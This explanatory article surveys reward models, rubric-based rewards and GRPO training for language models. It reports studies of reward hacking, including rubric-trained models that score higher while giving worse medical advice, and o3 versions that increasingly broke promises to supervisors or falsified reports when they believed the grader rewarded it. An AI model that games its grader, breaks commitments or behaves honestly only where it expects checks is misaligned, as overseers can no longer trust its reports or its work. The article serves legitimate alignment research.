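loss = −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If the preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the other has 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network in place of a list of scores, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Like the scores in that model, the rewards mean something only relative to each other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so they cannot show whether an answer is good enough.

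With a rubric, an AI grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula with rubrics that language models had written from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the study's training weights to two invented answers.

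| Criterion | Weight | Long answer without the dose | Short answer with the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows each step of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
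| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 81% | 68% |

The long answer gets the higher reward although it never says how much to give.

Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The best answer in a bad group therefore still gets a positive signal, whether the rewards come from comparative judgments or rubric scores.

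### What a reward model picks up from preferences

Training can magnify a modest preference for padding in the judgments. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original odds of one kind of answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. In the earlier example, judges picked the padded memo 60 per cent of the time, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn a gap of about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds of padding rise about 58-fold, so a model that padded 10 per cent of its memos before training would pad about 86 per cent afterwards.

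This problem was known before 2025. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. Training against an ordinary reward model eventually lowered the gold score.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the verdicts of Skywork, a leading reward model. On AlpacaEval, which compares the model's answers with another model's, its win rate rose by 11.3 points. Correcting for length reduced the gain to 5.3 points, so length may explain about half of the original gain. On Arena-Hard, another test based on comparisons, correcting for style increased the gain from 3.8 to 7.5 points, so the training did more than make the model's answers longer.

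Reward models can also give very different scores to equally good answers. When a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", Skywork gave 33.1 to one correct sentence and 8.0 to another. An AI grader with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's scores would push the model towards one kind of sentence for no good reason.

The evidence on flattery and persuasive error is less direct. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, flattery reversed about a third of AI graders' comparisons, and a reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to reward flattery. Persuasive error can be worse. In the earlier example of two proofs, judges chose the polished proof with a false step 56 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If a model wrote both kinds of proof equally often before training, then by the same calculation about 92 per cent of its proofs would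 contain a false step afterwards.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Rubrics make the target explicit, but a model can still learn to meet the criteria without giving a good answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training rewarded, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, about whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI grader applied both sets, so the difference came from the criteria.

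The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in other text.

Length was not the main cause, though. Cutting the answers by 42 per cent left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the rubric would reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

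Grouping the criteria helped. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, so an easy point can't make up for a missed essential one in the same group. If the first four criteria in the bicarbonate example formed one group and the last three another, the long answer would score 32 per cent and the short one 68. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, in which a serious failure can also void a whole group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

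The collapse did not happen in every field. When AI judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but the rubric-trained one in writing, almost unanimously. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, so an overseer who relied on only one of them could reach either conclusion.

Errors by the AI grader are a separate problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 per cent at first to 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger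 grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Both graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. This makes a criterion with several requirements easy to exploit, so a grouped rubric still needs an accurate grader.

A stronger grader did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. The panel compared answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

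The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 per cent depended on whether it was correct or left something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. However, the panel consisted of AI models, and each setup had only one training run.

Developers have tried several remedies. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. It checks for hacking by having a stronger grader from another model family score the same answers.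 *RubricArmor* tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins.

### Which signal trains the better model?

Few experiments compare the two signals directly, and the format of the final test often favours one of them. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubric rewards improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. They measured these gains against a baseline in which an AI grader gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, and did not compare rubrics with preferences.

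In a follow-up on HealthBench questions, a model trained with the baseline grader scored 23.9 per cent and one trained with rubrics scored 32.0 per cent. The baseline result rose to 31.7 per cent when the grader was given a reference answer, and the rubric result reached 35.9 per cent when the rubrics were written with reference answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about the right answer, which either method could use. Training with physician-written rubrics produced a score of 34.8 per cent, about the same as training with AI-written ones.

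HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and GPT-4o-mini applied the criteria both in training and in the final evaluation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this kind of score can rise while medical decisions get worse. The GPQA result is better evidence of real improvement because GPQA questions have correct answers, but the gain was much smaller.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with reward models trained on preferences. They generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions and had a model write two responses to each. They used either the checklist scores or a reward model to pick the better response, then trained the model that wrote the responses to prefer it. Because they converted the checklist scores into pairwise choices before training, the experiment compares two ways of picking the better response.

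| Test | What it reports | Before training | Checklist | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | Instructions followed | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| InFoBench | Requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | Responses meeting every constraint | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Wins in comparisons | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | Wins in comparisons | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

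Checklists did better on the three tests that count requirements, and Skywork did better on the two that use comparisons. The paper's title is too strong for these results. Checklists were the safer choice because they lowered no scores, but Skywork was clearly better on AlpacaEval, even after correction for length (41.5 against 37.1).

Skywork was better than the checklists at predicting which of two responses people had labelled as better, with 90 per cent accuracy on difficult chat examples against 81 per cent. But training on its verdicts made the model worse at following detailed instructions. A high score on a test of judging therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a good model.

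Another argument for comparisons concerns noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that as a model improves, its answers become more alike and their individual scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The grader's random error then makes up more of the spread in scores. GRPO divides by that spread, so the training signal is as strong as before but more of it is noise. Direct comparison helps if the grader can still tell similar answers apart when it sees them together.

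*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from JudgmentBench's, tested this on research reports. A small model wrote eight reports for each question. Every method used the same AI grader and rubrics, and differed only in how it turned judgments into rewards. For the pairwise reward, the grader compared all 28 pairs, and each report's reward was its share of wins. The tournaments used knockout rounds to reduce the number of comparisons.

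| Reward | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores on each criterion, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate scores, with each criterion standardised first | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs compared | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The model scored 32.1 before training. Training on comparisons of all pairs of reports worked far better than training on a simple combination of separate scores. But standardising the scores on each criterion before combining them, so that criteria with little variation still counted, worked as well as comparing all pairs by the end of training. The simpler rubric reward may have done worse because of how it combined the scores, rather than because reports were judged separately. Pairwise training also took 89 hours, compared with an average of about 11 for the methods that scored reports separately.

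The table shows only the best of the ten tournament versions the researchers tried, so it overstates how well the tournament method typically did. After the second pass, the ten versions averaged 51.8, about one point above the pairwise and standardised rewards. Each result comes from one training run. The same model graded the reports during training and in the final test, so some of the gains may come from learning to write what that model scores highly.

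None of these trials trained models on both rubric scores and preferences from the same experts. Yang and colleagues say a lack of paired data has held back comparisons of the two. They released JudgmentBench partly to fill that gap, though length affected the lawyers' choices, and a model trained on those choices would learn that effect too.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

Developers can also use preferences to learn what a rubric should contain. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected experts' choices on 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The choices were hard because the researchers had kept only strong reports.

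They then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question. An AI grader scored both reports with the rubric, and the rubric writer received a reward of +1 if the report the experts preferred scored higher and −1 otherwise. It also received a reward for rubrics that another AI grader rated clear and complete, and a penalty for the wrong format.

| Method | Agreement with the experts' majority choice |
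|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 comparing the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Rubrics learned from preferences | 65.7% |

A general rubric did no better than guessing, which suggests that criteria such as "well organised" cannot distinguish between two good reports. The learned rubrics did about five points better than GPT-5's.

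The learned rubrics may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. The researchers treat the 71.4 per cent agreement between experts as a practical ceiling and conclude that the rubrics come close to it. That would be right if the experts always agreed on some pairs and guessed on the rest. But if every pair was equally hard, the same agreement rate would mean that each expert had an 83 per cent chance of picking the better report. The majority of three experts would then pick it about 92 per cent of the time, so a perfect rubric could agree with the majority at that rate.

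The learned rubrics also worked better as rewards. A research system that scored 41.8 before training reached 49.3 when trained with them, compared with 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 with the general rubric. AI judges scored the final reports and the experts did not compare them, so it is unclear whether the experts would have noticed a similar improvement.

A learned rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. If the experts preferred longer reports, the rubric might contain a criterion such as "covers the topic at length", which an overseer could delete. But the preference could be harder to notice in a criterion that sounds reasonable, such as "comprehensive". *Open Rubric System* (2026) has an AI grader apply criteria to two answers together, in both orders, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. This method predicted human preferences better than leading reward models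 on four benchmarks, though Skywork's results show that such accuracy doesn't guarantee better training.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

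The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They used documents instead of a simpler prompt because a model given the preferences in a prompt might have recognised the test and chosen the answer that looked best.

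In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while their choices between users and developers changed much less. The trend was clear on some coding tests and mixed on others.

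Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to exploit its tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These experiments suggest a limit to correcting either preferences or rubrics one fault at a time, although they do not compare the two. A model could learn to please either kind of judge. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a bad behaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards in that situation. For example, a developer who adds "does not invent citations" to a rubric might get a model that stops inventing them only where it expects someone to check.
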